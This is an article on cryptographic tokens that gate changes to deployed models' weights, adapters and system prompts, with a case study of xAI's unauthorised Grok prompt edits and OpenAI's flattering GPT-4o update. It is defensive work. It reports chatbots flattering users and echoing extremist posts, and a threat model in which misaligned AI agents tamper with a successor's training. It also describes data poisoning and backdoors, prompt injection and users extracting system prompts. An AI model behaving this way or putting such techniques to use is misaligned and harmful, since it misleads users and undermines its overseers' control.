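# Cryptographic authorisation tokens for changing deployed machine-learning models

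## What a modification token is and how it gates a change

A modification token is a signed, time-limited statement that permits one specified change to one specified version of a deployed machine-learning model. The approver holds the private key and issues a token by signing it. Before a change takes effect, a component of the serving system called the gate checks the token and blocks the change if the token is missing, forged, expired or issued for another version. The operator is the organisation that runs the model and its hardware. The approver can be the same organisation as the operator, or it can be an auditor, regulator or customer.

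A modification token authorises a specific change to a model and records that someone with the cryptographic key agreed to it, whereas ordinary access control determines who may access the model's files. Phones and routers have rejected unsigned updates for years on much the same principle. The components needed to do this for machine-learning models exist separately, but no widely adopted standard combines them into a single permission to modify a model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security controls, gives a fair idea of ordinary practice. For the weights of a deployed model, it lists encryption, role-based access and secure storage, and recommends version monitoring, but it does not include signed authorisation for changes.

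### The parts that can change

A deployed language model has several parts that an operator can change independently. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions in a large model. An adapter is a much smaller set of extra numbers that specialises the model for some task. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of every user's text. The computation graph determines which operations run and in what order. The sampling settings control how the system picks each word from the probabilities the model computes. The serving code loads all of this, feeds it requests and filters the results. Together these parts make up the model state, which is everything that determines the deployed system's behaviour.

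A token that covers only the weights therefore misses most of the ways a model's behaviour can be changed. Editing one line of a system prompt can change every answer without changing the weight file. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out that production systems may combine several models, adapters and prompt templates at run time, and that current systems cannot verify such a combination while still checking its parts efficiently. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, a study of self-modifying agents in credit checking, Akhtyamov (2026) lists further causes of changed behaviour that no log of approved edits will show: a provider swaps the hosted model, the decoding settings drift, an outside tool returns different data, or the contents of a retrieval database change. An operator who hosts the model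 can include the first two in the model state, but the tool and the database will probably stay outside any boundary the operator sets.

### Digests, signatures, nonces and expiry

The gate needs an identifier for each model version that nobody can forge, and a hash function can provide one. It takes data of any length and returns a short digest of fixed length; SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which describes a system for checking models and datasets on graphics processors, gives the two properties that matter: it is hard to find two inputs with the same digest, and hard to find an input that yields a given digest. Changing one weight in a billion produces a completely different digest.

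Engineers often use a Merkle tree to hash large models. The software splits the data into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the digests in pairs until one root digest remains. Processors can hash the blocks in parallel, and when one block changes, the software only has to recompute the hashes on the path from that block to the root. With 1,024 blocks, that takes 11 hash computations instead of 2,047. The same root digest can also cover different parts of the model state, such as each layer's weights, the adapter, the system prompt and the serving code.

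A public-key signature scheme uses a private signing key to produce signatures and a public key to check them. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a message is unaltered and that a holder of the private key signed it, but can't use the public key to produce signatures. Threshold signing is stricter and requires signatures from several key-holders. A message authentication code requires less computation than a signature, but it uses one shared secret to both create and check codes, so anyone who can check a code can also forge one.

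A signature does not expire on its own, so a signed permission needs something else to limit its reuse. A nonce, a number used once, lets the receiver recognise a repeated token. A counter does the same with numbers that only increase, so the receiver does not need to remember every old value. An expiry time ends the permission at a fixed moment, provided the receiver's clock can be trusted.

### The token and the gate's checks

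Write H for the hash function, M for the current model state and P for the permitted protocol, which is the written or machine-readable procedure for making the change, with its limits and tests. The token is then

T = (H(M), H(P), scope, counter, expiry)

together with the approver's signature over all five fields. The scope states which part of the model state may change, and on which deployment. When a request arrives, the gate confirms the following:

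1. The signature verifies under the approver's public key, which the gate has held from the start.
2. The running model hashes to the H(M) in the token.
3. The procedure in the request hashes to H(P), and the request stays within the scope.
4. The counter is higher than the last one the gate accepted.
5. The gate's clock reads earlier than the expiry time.

If all five checks pass, the gate makes the change, hashes the new state, stores the counter and writes a log entry. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged. The gate checks the signature first because it can't trust the other fields until the signature is verified. The order of the remaining checks depends on how long each takes. Reading a counter is almost instant, but hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes by Spoczynski and Melara's estimate, so an engineer might well leave the second check until last.

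The closest published equivalent of this token is the firmware update manifest described by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz in *RFC 9124*, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force. The manifest accompanies a software update to a small connected device. Its format must provide for a signature, a digest of the new software and a sequence number that only increases; an expiry time is optional. For a differential update, which contains only the changes from the old version, the manifest must also carry an authenticated digest of the old version. That digest serves the same purpose as H(M), since an adapter is in effect a differential update. Moran and colleagues think it unlikely that applying a valid differential update to the wrong base would leave firmware that works but is vulnerable. An adapter added to the wrong weights of the right shape, however, will generally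 still run and produce fluent text, so the operator won't be alerted to the mistake as they would be if a device stopped working.

The same document explains why the scope has to include the deployment. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a valid manifest for a device on one network and send it to a device on another. The signature would still be valid, even though the second device's operator never approved the update.

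Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Secure Formal Raising*, use formal verification to study similar checks. In their model of a learning system and its teachers, a permit records who may act, the kind of operation allowed, the policy version it belongs to and a deadline. Each permit can be used only once, and any accepted policy update cancels it. They prove six invariants, including single use and version binding, and test a small C program across the 6,262 states reachable within set bounds and 72,329,329 transitions, finding no violations. Evidence about a requester's identity can be confirmed, refuted, missing or contradictory, and they show that a gate which accepts anything short of "confirmed" breaks the invariants. However, their permits cover tool calls and data exports, not policy updates, which instead require a confirmed teacher and the next version number. The model also leaves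 out cryptography, so the proof assumes that something else has established identity correctly, which a signature check could partly do.

Version matching is also commonly used without signatures. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that rejects an administrator's update unless it carries a tag for the current version of the record. This stops two administrators from overwriting each other's work, but the tag does not stop anyone who can read it from making a change. In a signed example from *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), the test system, the code review and the security scanner must each sign a statement before an AI agent may deploy software. Each statement contains an expiry time and the identifier of that one request, and a wrong identifier is treated as a replay or a substitution. The approvals are tied to the request, and the sample statement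 has no field for the version already running.

### An invented example

The following case and its digests are invented. An insurer runs a language model that drafts letters about claims, and an outside auditor holds the signing key. The drafts keep citing a form that the insurer has withdrawn. An engineer proposes to fix this with a low-rank update, which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many.

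The engineer writes the protocol as a file: train a rank-8 adapter for at most 2,000 steps on the dataset with digest 5d07…, run 1,200 stored cases through the new version, and discard the adapter if more than six cases that came out right before now come out wrong. The auditor reads the file, hashes it, takes the digest of the current state from the gate's log, and signs

T = (a3f1…, 77c2…, "adapter slot 1, claims deployment", 42, 14 May 18:00 UTC).

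At 09:10 on 14 May the engineer submits the token and the file. The signature verifies. The running state hashes to a3f1…, the file hashes to 77c2…, and the request touches only adapter slot 1. The last accepted counter was 41, and there are almost nine hours left. The gate now runs the protocol itself in a locked training environment, since otherwise it would have only the engineer's word that the adapter came from that file. Training and testing finish at 12:25, with four cases worse than before. Because three hours have gone by, the gate repeats its checks. It then loads the adapter, hashes the new state and writes this entry:

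| Field | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 118 |
| Time | 14 May, 12:41 UTC |
| State before | a3f1… |
| Protocol | 77c2… |
| Token counter | 42 |
| Test result | 4 of 1,200 cases worse (limit 6) |
| State after | 9be4… |
| Hash of entry 117 | c05a… |

The last line chains the entries together, so removing or reordering one breaks verification. Akhtyamov uses the same kind of chain but writes the record before deployment. This order is safer because a crash between the two steps can't leave a deployed change unlogged, though it can leave a record of a change that was never deployed. All 540 logs from Akhtyamov's simulation, containing 43,814 records in total, passed verification. An operator who controls the log can still recompute every hash from some point onward, and only someone with an earlier copy would notice.

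### Replay and rollback

If somebody presents token 42 again that afternoon, the running state hashes to 9be4…, not the a3f1… in the token, so the second check fails. Binding a token to a model version is enough to prevent its reuse as long as the model does not return to that version.

Operators also roll models back to earlier versions. At 15:00 the insurer finds that the new adapter garbles policy numbers, so it restores the morning's version. A digest depends only on content, so the running state hashes to a3f1… again. Token 42 still has a valid signature, matches the state and protocol, and does not expire for another three hours. Only the counter prevents its reuse, because the gate has already accepted 42.

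The exact counter rule determines whether an older, unused token still works after a rollback. Suppose the auditor had also issued token 41 for state a3f1…, covering a different adapter, and the engineer had never used it. (The gate's last accepted counter would then have been 40.) After the rollback, a gate that keeps a list of used counters would accept token 41, but a gate that requires a number higher than any it has accepted would refuse it. The firmware document's rule is close to the second: devices must reject a manifest whose sequence number is smaller than the one on board. That rule allows an equal number, which is harmless when a device reinstalls the same software but would let a modification token work twice, so the gate must also reject a token whose number equals the highest it has accepted.

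The counter must also be stored outside anything a rollback restores. Restoring an entire server from last night's snapshot also restores last night's counter, leaving only the expiry time to prevent a replay. Expiry needs a clock that the attacker cannot set. Moran and colleagues warn that a flawed time source can allow an old update to be installed as if it were new, and they ask for clocks that keep moving forward across power cycles and updates.

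The gate has to treat a return to an earlier version as a change. An attacker may want an old version back because its weaknesses are public by then; with firmware, the attacker sends an old but valid manifest with an old but valid image. But an operator with a misbehaving model wants the previous version back within minutes. In Drechsler and Plump's model, the policy version can only rise by one, so old content can return only as a new version, with fresh approval. This rule suggests a way to handle both cases with a restore token that names the bad state as its starting point and carries the next counter value. The auditor in the example could not have signed this token in the morning, because nobody knew the digest 9be4… until the adapter existed.

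### Approving a result or approving a procedure

That last difficulty comes from the main design choice in any such scheme, which is whether to sign a procedure or the digest of the finished model. The insurer's auditor signed a procedure. If the auditor had signed the digest instead, the gate would have loaded only a model state that matched it.

Signing the finished model ties the approval to its exact bytes. The approver can test the same bytes that will run, and verification fails if even one weight is altered. Tools for signing and verification exist, notably a library for models of any size announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). However, the model must exist before anyone can approve it, so every update has to wait for the approver at the end of training.

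A signature on the procedure can come weeks in advance and can cover work that runs overnight, but it doesn't specify the exact model that will result. Computing that model in advance usually won't solve this, because training involves random choices and hardware-specific optimisations, which Spoczynski and Melara count among the obstacles to reproducible builds. Two honest runs of the same protocol will usually produce models with different digests.

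So an approver of procedures depends heavily on the tests written into them. Akhtyamov's simulation compares two protocols that an approver could have signed in good faith. A simulated agent screens credit applicants, the rule it should apply changes, and a search program proposes edits to the agent. The first protocol admits an edit only if it brings a statistically significant reduction in the type of error that prompted it and spoils at most 0.5% of the stored cases that the agent had handled correctly. Over 90 runs, it admitted 144 of 7,449 candidates, and none of the 144 increased error on held-out history. The second protocol requires only that an edit reduce the errors visible in recent cases. With the same search program, it admitted 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of the 90 runs the agent ended up missing more than a tenth of the cases it should have flagged. False alarms had gone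 down because the agent had largely stopped raising alarms.

The strict test rejected every candidate when the stored cases were still labelled under the old rule, and in the hardest setting its fixed tolerance blocked the correct repair in half the runs. The experiment uses only synthetic data, a simple rule in place of a language model, and a library built to contain the right repair. The results are decent evidence that the choice of test matters a great deal, but the experiment did not test whether a real language model would find good repairs.

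Repeated updates make the testing problem worse. If each bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty independent bad candidates will pass. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) addresses this with a no-regression test that spreads an error budget across successive updates, so that one guarantee covers the whole chain. Each test produces a record from which an outsider can recompute the verdict. A permitted protocol could require such a test, and the gate could then check the record instead of relying on the operator's word.

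An approver can also sign both the procedure and the resulting model. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), an engineer submits a model, a dataset and training parameters to a training platform, and the platform signs a record that links those inputs to the resulting model. If the procedure was signed beforehand, the gate can use this record to check that the approved procedure produced this particular file. Much of the trust then shifts to the platform, which in the proof of concept signs everything with a single key of its own. The gate in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) checks signatures and provenance claims of this kind and can allow, block or quarantine a model. Quarantine seems suited to a model that has not yet been approved but whose procedure has. Firmware systems similarly separate the right to author an update from the right to qualify it for a given network, and a device can require proof of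 both.

### Weights that never stop changing

Continual learning, in which a deployed model keeps adjusting its weights while in use, makes signing results almost unworkable. At one training step per second, a model passes through 86,400 states a day, each with its own digest, so any token that contains H(M) is out of date before the approver finishes signing it. On the figures above, hashing cannot keep up either. Spoczynski and Melara expect problems even at a much slower pace, since a typical deployment may need to verify dozens of model variants daily, which takes hours of processor time. A Merkle tree saves work when an update changes only a few layers, but very little when every weight changes slightly at each step.

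One response is to limit which weights can change. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, observe that existing locks against unlicensed use often assume a static model and largely fail once the owner keeps updating it. Their system restricts all later updates to a chosen subset of the weights, which also serves as the access key. They aim to protect intellectual property, but the same restriction would help a gate, because the digest of the frozen weights never changes and the protocol only has to set limits for the rest.

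Akhtyamov goes further and forbids all weight changes, allowing only prompts, tool logic and the way these combine to change. Akhtyamov argues that a weight update is continuous and does not break down into named changes that a supervisor can review. Akhtyamov concedes that the system can then never learn anything that prompts and tool logic cannot express. The argument is strong against continual training but seems to overreach when applied to adapters. An adapter is a discrete file with a digest, and an operator can remove it. A reviewer does lack a readable account of what its numbers do, but many prompt edits also have effects that are hard to predict from the text.

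Without such a restriction, an outside checker has little evidence to use. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security analysis of the models that Apple ships on its devices, found eleven model files marked as updatable, from three families that predict things like a user's interactions and streaming bandwidth. The format lets a training process replace weights at run time, and the platform does not check signatures on them. Legitimate personalisation and tampering therefore look the same in the file. The analysis did not observe the update process writing to the shipped copies, so the finding is a design weakness rather than evidence of an attack.

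For a model that learns continuously, the remaining option is a token that authorises a session. It specifies the starting state, the protocol, the maximum number of steps and an expiry time, and it requires periodic digests in the log. The token then covers any state the protocol can reach from the starting state, instead of one exact state, so the protocol's limits must provide the control that the digest provided before.

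### Between the check and the use

All of this works only if what runs is what the gate checked. When it isn't, security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack, and it can occur at more than one point in a gate.

Conditions can change between the decision to modify a model and the modification itself. In the invented example, the gap is three hours, long enough for the auditor to withdraw approval or for another update to be applied. Drechsler and Plump handle this by repeating every check against the current state at the moment of commitment. In one of their scenarios, a teacher revokes a permit after the system has chosen an action, so the action fails. Their guarantee depends on the final check and the change forming one indivisible step, which is fairly easy to arrange on a single thread but takes substantial engineering when a model is spread over many servers.

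The longer exposure comes after the file is verified. Typically, a server's main processor reads the weights from disk, hashes them, confirms that the digest matches and copies them to a graphics processor, which may then run them for weeks. An attacker can swap the file after it is hashed, alter the data while it is being copied, or write to memory later. Google (2025) recommends verifying a model's signature before any usage, at upload, at deployment and before further training, which shortens the exposure but does not protect the running copy.

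Gan and Ghodsi's software checks a model closer to when it is used, by hashing it on the graphics processor as it loads. They report that this is up to 269 times faster than a conventional baseline, which could take up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model of about 1.6 billion parameters. That speed makes it practical to check a model every time it loads. Their threat model excludes tampering after the model has reached the graphics processor's memory. Spoczynski and Melara also verify on the graphics processor and present this as closing the gap between check and use, but they list hardware attestation (a hardware-signed report of what a machine is running) and tamper-proof verification as capabilities that depend on future Intel hardware.

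A load-time check also misses changes made to data during inference. Accelerators for compressed language models repeatedly move weights and intermediate results through memory, and if that memory is untrusted, the data can change between uses. *SILK* (2026) therefore hides small check values in the least significant bits of the data and verifies them throughout inference.

When a gate checks that a modification token matches the running model, it must check the copy in memory. If that copy has changed, a gate that hashes the file on disk will keep approving updates to a model that is no longer running. An attacker who can write directly to memory can also change the model without a token.

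### A published credential bound to a model version

Two published designs from 2026 tie cryptographic records to a particular version of a model. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed statements for training data, weights, compressed versions, deployments and individual outputs. Each statement contains the hash of the one before. The chain is evidence of which model an operator has deployed, but it does not authorise changes to that model. The document was an individual's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, never a standard, and it expired on 2 October 2026.

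The closer match in form is a credential from Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*. Their scheme, KeyObf, serves a model owner who ships a model to customers' devices and wants only paying customers to run it. The credential for user i is

L = (MID, v, UID, H_M, N, C, T)

where MID identifies the model, v is its version number, UID identifies the user, and H_M is a SHA-256 digest. N is a random nonce, C an encrypted payload, and T an authentication tag (not to be confused with the token T above). The digest covers the model file and the software library that runs it, joined in a fixed order with their lengths stated, so it takes in part of the serving code as well as the weights.

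The encrypted payload holds a factor the model needs to produce correct outputs. Before shipping the model, the owner multiplies the weights of certain layers by a factor α, so a later layer must multiply by 1/α. KeyObf splits this correction into two factors, 1/α = r_emb · r_key. The model ships with r_emb, while r_key exists only in encrypted form in the credential. At each inference, the library compares the identifiers, recomputes the digest and tries to decrypt r_key. If the user, version or digest does not match, decryption fails and the library rejects the request. In tests on six image-classification networks, accuracy changed by an average of 0.01 percentage points, while average inference time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds.

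The credential shares a modification token's version binding but few of its other features. It controls who may use a model. It contains no procedure, counter or expiry time, and its nonce is used for encryption, so nothing marks a credential as spent and a user presents the same one every time. The user also holds the secret key used to compute the tag and could produce a valid tag, so a credential proves little to a third party. Song and colleagues leave revocation, online updates and limits on time or number of uses to future work. They say the digest check prevents accidental use of a credential with the wrong version but does not guarantee resistance to tampering, because the library that performs the check runs on the user's own device.

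They found that when an attacker bypassed that check, a model without the split factors ran normally, but one with them produced useless output because the correction was still missing. Attackers who searched for the missing factors succeeded within 2,000 queries in all three trials when there were only ten factors, but in none when there were 88 or more. A modification token doesn't have this protection. It contains a permission but nothing the new model needs in order to run, so an operator who patches the gate to skip its checks can install any change, and the changed model will work.

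## Unauthorised changes from inside: the Grok system-prompt edits of 2025

In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company, seems to have had no gate that an insider would have needed to patch before changing the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. Grok answers questions on its own website and replies to posts on X, the social network that xAI also owns. xAI said that an employee changed the prompt without approval in February and again in May. Users on X noticed the results both times.

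### What changed, and for how long

The February edit added an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". eWeek reported that it came to light when a user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print its instructions. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed that the line was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his explanation that the employee who made the edit had come from OpenAI, thought it would help, and pushed it without asking anyone at the company. Babuschkin said that xAI reverted the edit as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved. News reports describe the block as brief but don't give its duration.

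Babuschkin also said, according to eWeek, that code reviewers had missed the change, which seems to conflict with the claim that it was made "without asking anyone". It matters a good deal for an authorisation token whether the employee pushed the line straight to the live system or reviewers had a chance to see it and let it through.

The May edit is better documented because xAI issued a statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X. The new text told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The bot then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about why business software is hard to replace.

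xAI gave a start time for the edit but no end time. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* puts the episode at several hours that Wednesday, and the bot appeared normal the next day. By the Thursday, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported, the company had investigated and reversed the change. Its effects are also uncertain. Grok had questioned the Holocaust death toll at around the same time, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

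xAI said only that someone had circumvented its existing process for prompt changes. It did not name the employee, explain how they got past review or publish the wording. Grok produced some wording when users asked, including an order to accept the genocide narrative as real, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that a language model is not a reliable source on its own instructions. In February, by contrast, a member of staff had confirmed what the chatbot printed. A gate's log would have let anyone who later obtained the text check it by hashing it and comparing the digest with the log entry.

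### xAI's promises and their state in 2026

xAI promised three things after the May edit. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

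Outsiders can easily check only the first promise. xAI did start publishing its prompts and was still doing so in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of company practice, lists published prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI inserts before outside developers' requests. Of the other seven companies in the comparison, only Anthropic published its prompts, and only for its own website and mobile apps.

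The published record was incomplete, though. After a further incident in July 2025, xAI quoted the prompt text it blamed, and Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text appeared nowhere in the published history. He attributed the gap to a manual publishing process and suggested that the repository should update itself whenever a new prompt went live. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, xAI apparently added instructions against misuse in late August and published them only afterwards.

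At the end of May 2026, the *grok-prompts* page on SourcePulse, an outside tracker, listed the repository's last change as six months old and rated the maintainers' responsiveness as inactive. An undated summary on the same page calls the repository actively updated, but the dated field is better evidence. Given how often xAI edited its prompts in 2025, it more likely stopped publishing the edits than left the prompts unchanged for six months.

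The other two promises concern internal procedure, and there is no comparable public evidence of either. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, describes a safety strategy focused on the model's behaviour, such as whether users can persuade it to ignore its restrictions or whether it tends to deceive them, which is a separate matter from who may edit a prompt. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether an xAI employee could repeat the May edit today.

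### The gate and the May edit

Suppose that xAI had run a gate on the servers that load the bot's prompt, with someone other than the employee as approver. The employee submits the new prompt at 3:15 a.m. without a token, so the gate has no signature to verify and rejects the prompt at the first check.

A more determined employee might attach a token from an earlier, legitimate edit, but the state digest or the counter would expose the reuse. An unused token for a different edit would fail the third check, because the hash of the employee's text would not match the value the approver signed.

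Prompt edits are easier to authorise with a token than retrained weights. An edit replaces the old text with new text, which the approver can read in full in a few minutes and sign before it goes live. The approver may still misjudge how the model will respond to the text, but an instruction to ignore all sources critical of the company's owner is not hard to spot.

The gate's position matters as much as its checks. xAI already required review of prompt changes, and the employee got round it. A gate on the code repository alone might also have failed, because someone with access to the live servers can often change a file there directly. A gate in the serving system checks the prompt when the server loads it, however the file got there. This gate would work only if the employee could not edit its code or replace its public key. xAI has not explained how the employee avoided review, so outsiders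 cannot tell whether the same access would have let them do either.

A gate that covered only the weights would have missed the edit, because the edit changed only the prompt and the gate would have had no request to examine. An auditor who hashed the weight file that afternoon would have found a match even while the bot was telling users about South Africa. A gate over the full model state stores a combined digest r = H(w, p), where w is the digest of the weights and p is the digest of the prompt. The edit leaves w unchanged but replaces p with p′, so the state now hashes to H(w, p′), which does not match r.

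The prompts that xAI published are templates with slots that the serving code fills at run time, so a digest that covers the prompt has to include both the template and the code that fills it. It can't include the contents of the slots, such as a user's post or web search results, because these differ with every request.

That leaves the model open to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read and so changes its behaviour without altering any state that the gate hashes. This may have happened in August 2026, when Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination. If so, no token would have prevented it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes the explanation to the chatbot itself, however, so it deserves the same caution as Grok's account of its prompt in May.

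Whether the gate would have stopped the February edit depends on which of Babuschkin's remarks one gives more weight. If the employee pushed the line without review, the gate would have blocked it because it had no signature. If reviewers looked at the change and missed the problem, they might well have signed a token for it. A signing step may make reviewers read more carefully, but no signature scheme can rule out a careless approval.

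### Changes that the developers approved

Two other changes from 2025 went wrong even though the developer made them. In late April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said afterwards that the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, and that it had released the update although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had no release test for flattery. OpenAI also thought that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed to the problem.

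An approver who had seen those results would probably have signed. The token would have been valid, all five checks would have passed, and the gate would have installed the flattering model. A permitted protocol that included a test for flattery, or let a tester's objection block the release, might have helped. But somebody has to think of such a test first, because the gate can only enforce the tests that the approver wrote down.

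xAI made the second change itself. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 8 July 2025) described new xAI instructions that told Grok to assume media viewpoints are biased. That same month, after a software update, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI said that an outdated instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect statements had slipped into the system prompt, and Grok ended up copying the tone of the extremist posts it was replying to. xAI took Grok offline, found the instruction and removed it.

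xAI did not call this change unauthorised, so it presumably went out through the normal release process, and an approver would presumably have signed for it. The scope field might have made a difference, however. If the approver had signed for new serving code only, and the update also brought back an old line of the prompt, the digest of the prompt would have changed when the token gave no permission for that. The gate would have refused the whole update until someone explained the discrepancy. A token with a broad scope, such as "July release, all components", would have let the old line through with everything else.

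The gate would not have checked the content of xAI's next changes either. The revised prompt still instructed Grok to treat media sources as biased and to make politically incorrect claims if it had good evidence for them. In mid-July the company edited the prompt again, because Grok had been looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025) recorded that one of the new lines required responses to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Reasonable people disagree about some of these instructions, but xAI had the authority to approve each of them, and a token would have shown only that it had done so.

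These repairs also show a drawback of requiring tokens. During an incident, a company may need to edit a prompt several times in a few days, and each edit requires a fresh token. If the approver is an outside body that takes two days to respond, the harmful version keeps running in the meantime. Any workable scheme therefore needs an approver on call.

### Attacks that come before the signature

Employees made both unauthorised edits, and rather clumsily. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider a wider range of attackers in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They say a system has integrity if it is free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. Their four kinds of attacker are states, insiders, misaligned AI agents (systems that have developed goals their developers did not intend) and terrorist groups. A token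 can stop an attacker who changes a deployed model, but not one who corrupts the training data before there is any version to sign. Judging by the access each attacker is likely to have, the four divide as follows.

| Attacker | Estimated likelihood | Changing a deployed model (a token can block this) | Corrupting the model before signing (a token cannot block this) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Highest of the four | Break in or recruit staff, then swap the weights or the prompt | Poison public data, or private data through a recruit |
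| Insiders, including executives | Moderate | Use existing access to swap weights or edit a prompt | Poison the private data used late in training |
| Misaligned AI agents | Low at present, may rise soon | Possible if the agent can reach the serving system | Tamper with the training of a successor model |
| Terrorist groups | Moderate, with less chance of success than states | Few have the skill | Crude poisoning of public data |

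Executives are the difficult case in the second row. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might expose them. A token blocks an executive who tries to edit a prompt alone, but does much less against one who tells the approver to sign. This is part of the larger problem of an operator that controls its own authorisation process.

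Poisoning means planting harmful examples in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a particular phrase. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoning as the main route for all such attacks, partly because anyone can put text on the public internet, where developers collect data for the first and largest stage of training. Data for the later stages is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider, but the insider can study the company's filters and write examples that pass them. User ratings are a partial exception, since outsiders can supply them in bulk and could use them to push a model gradually towards the answers they want.

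Their other reason is that crude changes to the weights are comparatively easy to detect. If an attacker sets weights to zero, the zeros remain in the model, and adding random noise causes a sudden rise in error compared with saved checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers keep during training. They worry about one direct attack, in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the real one. They propose signing checkpoints and verifying them at each stage to prevent this, and a token gate would also work against it.

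Souly and colleagues, whose work Banerjee and Aarne cite, found that only 250 malicious documents could backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number stayed roughly constant as models grew, so training on more data does not meaningfully dilute the poison and makes the 250 documents harder to find.

A calculation in the same report shows that filtering has to be extremely accurate to cope with this. The 250 documents came to about 287,000 word fragments, the units in which a language model reads text. The calculation assumes a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion fragments, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. The attacker would then have to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million fragments, for enough to survive, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. The calculation also assumes that the figure of 250 holds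 for a model nearly 400 times larger than the largest one tested, which nobody has shown. It favours the defender by assuming that the filter never discards good text.

Training-data poisoning has been reported outside the laboratory at least once. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. If DeepSeek had required a signature before release, its approver would presumably have signed R1 with the flaw inside, and the gate would then have protected the poisoned model from tampering just as it would a clean one.

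A gate that covers the prompt may still limit what a backdoor can do. Banerjee and Aarne mention that an attacker could put the trigger in a malicious system prompt, where it would affect every conversation at once. The gate would block that edit, so the attacker would have to deliver the trigger some other way, for example in a file that the model reads while working on a customer's code.

### Approval by more than one person

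Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several parties authorise a new model before it goes into production, and that an independent party verify that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. Logs should record who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it was meant to behave. They also recommend that operators periodically compare running models with reference digests, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

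These controls cover much of what a token does when the approver signs a finished model. They bind an approval to a particular version and record who gave it. They don't include an expiry time, a counter or a signed procedure for future changes, and the prompt is mentioned only in a footnote. Requiring a second approver would have blocked the May edit if one employee acted alone and the servers enforced the requirement. In February, reviewers missed the change, and a second approver could have missed it too.

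In a separate essay, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee considers how someone might make a model covertly serve one person's interests. He thinks a plain-language instruction in the prompt is an implausible method, because colleagues could read it and users could extract it. The February edit supports this, since a user got Grok to print the offending line. Instructions in a hidden code that the model has learned to read would be harder to catch. Users noticed the Grok edits quickly, but this is only limited reassurance, because the public doesn't hear about edits that go undetected.

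The essay's remedies are ordinary features of code-hosting services. One is a file that names the people who must approve changes to the prompt. Another is branch protection, which stops anyone from pushing changes directly to the main version of the code. Banerjee would also give safety staff access to the prompt and its change history. These measures need little new research, and Banerjee expects the main obstacle to be getting companies to adopt them, since they slow engineers down. They protect only the repository, so a server that accepts a prompt file without checking its signature will still run any text someone puts in that file.

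## Signing finished models: the OpenSSF standard

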